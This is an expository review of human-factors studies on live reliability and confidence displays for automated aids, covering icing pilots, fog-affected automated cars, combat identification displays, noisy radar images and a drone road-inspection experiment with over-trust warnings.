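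## Showing reliability as conditions change

A live reliability display updates its figure as conditions change, so users don't have to remember from a briefing which figure applies. The new figure can improve their decisions only if it changes what they should do.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator working alone is right 75% of the time in both. The aid's average is 70%, so an operator who knows only the average should always work alone. With a live reliability figure, the operator can use the aid in clear air and work alone in fog, and will be right (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5% of the time. If fog cut the operator's own accuracy to 45%, the aid would be the better choice in both conditions and the live figure would not improve accuracy.

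### Pilots flying into ice

Later work on live displays often cites *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots used an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence in its own performance, which changed during the experiment. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, reports the values as a fixed 70% for the first group and 89%, 50% or 25% for the second.

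Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. According to Spain, pilots with the fixed figure tended to follow the aid too often. They saw 70% every time, so they had no reason to treat one recommendation differently from the next, as they would have if one had been rated 89% and another 25%.

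Spain objects that the experiment measured how often pilots followed the aid, which does not establish what they felt about it. The result also may not fully carry over to a recognition aid. A pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis soon finds that the aircraft is not recovering and can try something else, but an operator who accepts a wrong label in fog may never find out. A live figure would therefore have to prevent the operator from accepting the wrong label.

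### Drivers in snow and fog

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a live display for drivers, using a simulated automated car in snow. The instrument panel showed the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars, as Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe in *Automation Transparency*. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. They may have learned when it was safe to look away, since a display that only made them more cautious would have kept their eyes on the road.

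Kunze and colleagues then ran their own experiment in fog with 34 drivers. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver searched for targets on a tablet. Visibility varied in four steps between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. For half of the drivers, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat with the rate in figures beside it. The heart beat 50 times a minute in the best visibility and 140 times in the worst, and the panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

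At the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. At that speed a car covers about 220 metres in seven seconds, more than twice the visibility, so the stopped vehicle was probably still hidden when the request came. Drivers with the display kept a larger safety margin. The shortest time to collision during their manoeuvre averaged 2.8 seconds, against 1.6 for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, which suggests they were better prepared for what they had to do.

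Other measures fit that explanation. As the fog thickened before the failure, drivers with the display reduced the share of time they spent looking at the tablet by about 22 percentage points, while the other group's division of attention did not change significantly. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked about the surrounding traffic, drivers with the display answered more questions correctly.

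Both groups of drivers could see the fog through the windscreen. But when asked to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely, only drivers with the display gave lower ratings as visibility fell. It seems people can see that conditions are bad without concluding that the automation is affected.

The ratings do not show that the drivers' trust was calibrated, because the car had no separate success rate for each level of fog and drove faultlessly until its one failure. The heartbeat followed visibility, and a driver who had just watched it speed up might give a lower percentage for that reason alone. The gaze and takeover results are harder to explain this way. All drivers also met the fog in the same order, with the worst conditions near the end.

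Drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks than the other group in every condition, including the clearest. They looked at the display about 12% of the time and reported significantly more effort, and some disliked having to keep checking for changes. An operator who checked such a display while searching foggy video would have less time for the search.

Showing confidence can also slow the user's own decision. In *Can you rely on me*, a driving-simulator study with 49 participants, an automated car was unsure what a pedestrian would do, and people could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer to do so when the car showed its intended decision with a confidence value. The extra time might be useful in a doubtful case, but not if the pedestrian is already close.

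### Pies, meshes and labels

*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) lists many ways designers have shown reliability, including percentages, icons that fill up, bars beside a car's main instruments, and circles around a position on a map. It also mentions pie charts and colour density for telling friends from enemies in combat.

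In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared two such formats for a combat identification aid. A pie chart showed the aid's reliability by the size of a slice, and a random mesh, a patch of small, randomly scattered coloured cells, showed it by the density of the colour. The researchers also compared an integrated display, which put the reliability in the symbol that gave the identification, with a separate display, which put it elsewhere.

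With a separate display, a user can read "enemy" and act on it without looking at the reliability. An integrated display makes that harder because the user sees both in one glance. The mesh makes it harder still because the identification itself looks different when reliability is lower. At 60%, the patch is visibly broken up, while a pie is still a clean shape that the user has to read and then apply to the aid's answer.

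The mesh helped mainly when the aid was less reliable. One likely reason is that a mesh at 95% looks almost solid, so it differs little from a plain coloured symbol. Users also have less to gain from the mesh at that level, because they will nearly always be right if they simply follow the aid. When reliability is low, automatically following the aid causes more errors, and a symbol that conveys uncertainty could prevent some of them. The random pattern is hard to read exactly, though, so a number would be better for a user who needs to know whether the aid's reliability is above or below 75%.

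Newer comparisons also favour displays that users cannot overlook. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing how probable a target's identity was on a military map. One was a label that was always visible, and the other was a dot that revealed the probability when the user moved the pointer over it. Users understood the situation better with the label. The sample was small, and the experiment compared only these two designs.

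Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of automated driving in two online studies, with 280 and 238 participants, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. The participants were not driving, so the studies measured how well they understood the display but not what they would have done at the wheel. Fröhlich and colleagues note that verbal labels such as "low uncertainty" can mislead, and that people decide differently depending on whether the same uncertainty is described positively or negatively.

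Their review also includes displays that failed. In one study, people using an automatic form-filling tool on a phone were slightly slower and made more errors when the tool showed how reliable each entry was.

### A confidence score on noisy radar images

Some of these failures could come from how people interpret a score, and Spain tested this with images that were hard to see. The analysis covered 106 people, 80 with an aid and 26 without. They saw each simulated radar image, with moderate or severe noise added, for one second and then said whether it contained a target. On some trials the aid gave no report. On the rest, it reported that a target could be present and gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%.

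The scores were accurate, because 75% of the images scored 75% contained a target, and the same held for scores of 50% and 25%. A score of 25% was as useful as one of 75%, since it meant that three images in four had no target. Yet people trusted the aid's advice less when the score was low. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust was 3.07 at 75%, 2.57 at 50% and 2.49 at 25%. Spain concludes that they took a low score as a sign of a poor aid, when they should have taken it as evidence that there was no target.

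People's answers followed the scores. They reported a target in 75% of images scored 75%, 54% of those scored 50%, and 36% of those scored 25%. This wastes information when the image shows almost nothing, even though it looks like good calibration. Someone who cannot see any difference between the images should always answer "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%, and would be right 75% of the time at both scores. If the same person answered at the observed rates, they would be right 62.5% of the time at the high score and 57% at the low one.

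The aid did not significantly improve sensitivity, with an average d' of 0.29 with it and 0.31 without it. But this comparison probably leaves out the aid's main benefit. The published values for the separate scores average about 0.3, which suggests that Spain calculated d' at each score and then averaged the results. Among images with the same score, the score cannot help anyone tell targets from empty scenes. If all the scored images were pooled, a person who saw nothing and answered at the observed rates would reach a d' of about 0.33 from the scores alone.

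Trust varied with the system's description as well as with the live score. Half of the aided participants read that the system was a state-of-the-art military product, and the other half that it was a mediocre one, though its advice was identical in both cases. Trust averaged 2.92 with the state-of-the-art description and 2.50 with the mediocre one. That difference is about 70% as large as the difference in trust between live scores of 75% and 25%.

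### The drone inspection experiment

In experiments so far, live reliability figures have mostly changed what people did, but Okamura and Yamada found a case in which people hardly responded to a display showing a steep fall in reliability. Their online participants flew a simulated drone along a route and had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 stretches of road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could click "Auto" to let the drone inspect the road or "Manual" to examine the picture themselves.

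The instructions said that people succeeded in 75% of manual inspections on average, and that the automatic inspection was very reliable but could be affected by weather and sunlight. An indicator in the bottom left corner of the screen showed the automatic inspection's current reliability throughout.

For the first six checkpoints, the weather was fine and the automatic inspection aid was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, with sound effects and poor visibility, and the indicator fell as the aid's reliability dropped to 50%. The aid's sensitivity (d') fell from 1.8 to 0.1, so it could barely distinguish damaged roads from undamaged ones.

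One group had only the indicator. Participants in four other groups also received a cue when the software classified them as over-trusting the aid, meaning that they chose it although they would do better themselves. The software was designed on the assumption that everyone would do better themselves in the storm. It gave the cue when a participant chose "Auto" and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue came just after the click, so it could affect only later choices.

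The cues were a red warning triangle, a tone that fell in pitch, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, and a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." The table compares checkpoints 1 to 6 with checkpoints 10 to 15, when the cues could have had an effect.

| Cue | Participants | Manual choices, fine weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct in storm, predicted | Correct in storm, observed |
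|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 58% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 63% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 63% | 62% |
| Verbal warning | 29 | 17% | 63% | 73% | 72% |

Manual inspection rose from 15% to 22% in the group without a cue, but the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was significant in all four groups with cues, and was by far the largest with the verbal warning. During the storm, the verbal group inspected manually significantly more often than either the group without a cue or the group with the cartoon. No other difference between groups was significant.

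The predicted figures check whether these choices can account for the results. Manual inspections during the storm were right 86% of the time, so a group that makes a share m of its inspections manually should be right in

m × 86% + (1 − m) × 50%

of all cases. For the group without cues, this is 0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50%, or 58%. For the verbal group, it is 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50%, or 73%. All five predictions come within two percentage points of the observed results, so the choice between "Auto" and "Manual" explains nearly all of the difference in accuracy. The verbal group still fell well short of the 86% it might have reached by inspecting everything manually.

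The statistical evidence for better performance is mixed. The verbal group had a significantly higher d' than the group without cues (0.92 versus 0.38), but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. Each person's result for the storm came from only six checkpoints, and about two of those would contain a pothole. A difference of 12 percentage points is less than one checkpoint per person.

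The result for the indicator is also uncertain. Based on the published test, the true change in the group without cues could be anywhere from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 20. Every group had the indicator, so the experiment could not show whether people would have changed their behaviour as much without it.

The analysis includes only the 116 of 194 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The other 78 had flown the drone away from the route. This left groups of 18 to 29 people. People who could not steer the drone might have responded differently to the indicator.

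The storm darkened the simulated world but did not make manual inspection less accurate. People who inspected manually were right about 81% of the time in fine weather and 86% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore covers the case in which only the aid's sensing is degraded. If fog had also blurred the road pictures, the warning might have pushed people towards manual inspection when it was no better than the aid. The manual figures come only from people who chose to inspect manually, who may have been better at it than the rest.

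### Why a visible figure may go unused

Participants may not have noticed the indicator, which was in a corner of the screen, because they were also steering a drone. Pilots can miss changes in weather symbols that are in plain view on a cockpit display. The flashing panel in the study by Kunze and colleagues drew attention to each deterioration, which could be partly why the drivers in that study responded. But the thunder and darkness in the drone experiment were hard to miss, and the instructions had said that weather affected the aid.

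The verbal warning worked significantly better than the cartoon drone, although both appeared beside the "Auto" button for two seconds. This suggests that lack of attention was not the whole explanation, because any conspicuous cue there should then have worked about equally well. But Okamura and Yamada did not track participants' eyes or ask them later what they had seen, so some people may have overlooked the cartoon too.

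People might also have seen the indicator fall without understanding what it meant for their results. Okamura and Yamada favour an explanation of this kind, and think participants would have responded if the experiment had lasted longer. Feedback would normally help people make that connection, but participants were never told the correct answer. After an automatic inspection, the drone showed the road picture with its result for three seconds. Participants could have caught many of the aid's errors by examining the picture, but those who had clicked "Auto" to save effort would have had little reason to look.

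Alternatively, they may have understood the figure but not connected it with a decision. To use the indicator, a participant had to remember that manual inspection averaged 75% and compare this with the aid's current reliability at each checkpoint. The speech balloon made this unnecessary by showing a message that the choice they had just made was a bad one. Spain's participants, who saw a score just before most of their decisions, adjusted their answers readily even though they partly misunderstood the scores. This also suggests that a figure is more likely to affect behaviour when people see it as they make the decision it concerns.

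Manual inspection was also slower. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 seconds, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. On those estimates, inspecting all 22 checkpoints automatically would take 440 of the 510 seconds allowed. Someone who used the aid for the first six and inspected the other 16 manually would need 520 seconds and miss the target. A participant who valued finishing the route could therefore have had a good reason to keep using the aid in the storm, but the software would still have recorded over-trust.

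The time limit alone cannot explain the difference between groups, because the verbal group had the same limit and did most of its inspections manually. It may still explain part of the weak response to the indicator. People could have thought a faster inspection was worth some errors until a warning changed their minds.

The evidence most strongly suggests that the problem was the missing link between the figure and an action, but the verbal warning differed from the other cues in too many ways to prove this. It was explicit, it expressed disapproval, and people may have obeyed it because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. A better test would make both methods of inspection take the same time and compare two messages in the same balloon, such as "Automatic inspection is now 50% reliable" and "Inspect this one manually". Asking participants afterwards what the indicator had shown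 would help to distinguish those who missed it from those who saw it and carried on.

### When the warning or the display is wrong

To warn users when they over-trust an aid, software must detect when the aid has become less reliable than the user. In the drone experiment, the researchers controlled the weather, so the software always had correct information about it. In the field, the software would have to estimate both the aid's reliability and the user's. Tesla's system failed to recognise glare or airborne dust in several crashes, so it would not have triggered such a warning.

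The accuracies in the drone experiment suggest how much each kind of mistake would reduce a user's accuracy. If the software misses a storm, a user who keeps following the aid is right 50% of the time instead of 86%, a loss of 36 percentage points. If it gives a warning in fine weather, a user who obeys is right about 81% of the time instead of 90%, a loss of 9 points. By this measure, one missed storm lowers accuracy as much as four false warnings, so it would make sense to set the software to warn readily. But users who often receive false warnings may start to ignore them, and the experiment cannot show how soon because it included no false warnings. It also cannot show whether participants had adjusted their trust in the aid or had simply started to follow a second automated adviser.

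The displays in the driving and radar experiments were also accurate. Kunze and colleagues linked the heartbeat directly to the simulated visibility, and Spain chose the images to match the scores, so the results show what people can do with correct information. A real display might use the aid's own confidence scores, which can stay high in fog while accuracy falls sharply. Such a display could do more harm than a printed figure of 90%, because operators may suspect that the printed figure was measured in better weather but take a live reading of 90% in fog as a sign that the aid still works well.

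A display could instead use the aid's recent record, but that record always lags behind changes in conditions. Suppose the display shows the share of the last 100 answers that were right, and fog lowers the aid's accuracy from 90% to 60%. After 20 foggy images, the display would show (80 × 90% + 20 × 60%)/100, or 84%, and it would take another 80 foggy images to reach 60%. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for each image, which is hardest in fog.

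*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled the ice better than those with no aid. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

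In the drone experiment, people received a verbal warning that they had chosen badly, which resembled a command. People are more likely to act on such a warning than on a percentage in the corner of the display, so it may need to be based on more dependable information. Where the software cannot estimate how well the aid is working, the display could show that no valid figure is available for the present conditions. Operators would then at least know not to rely on the last figure shown.
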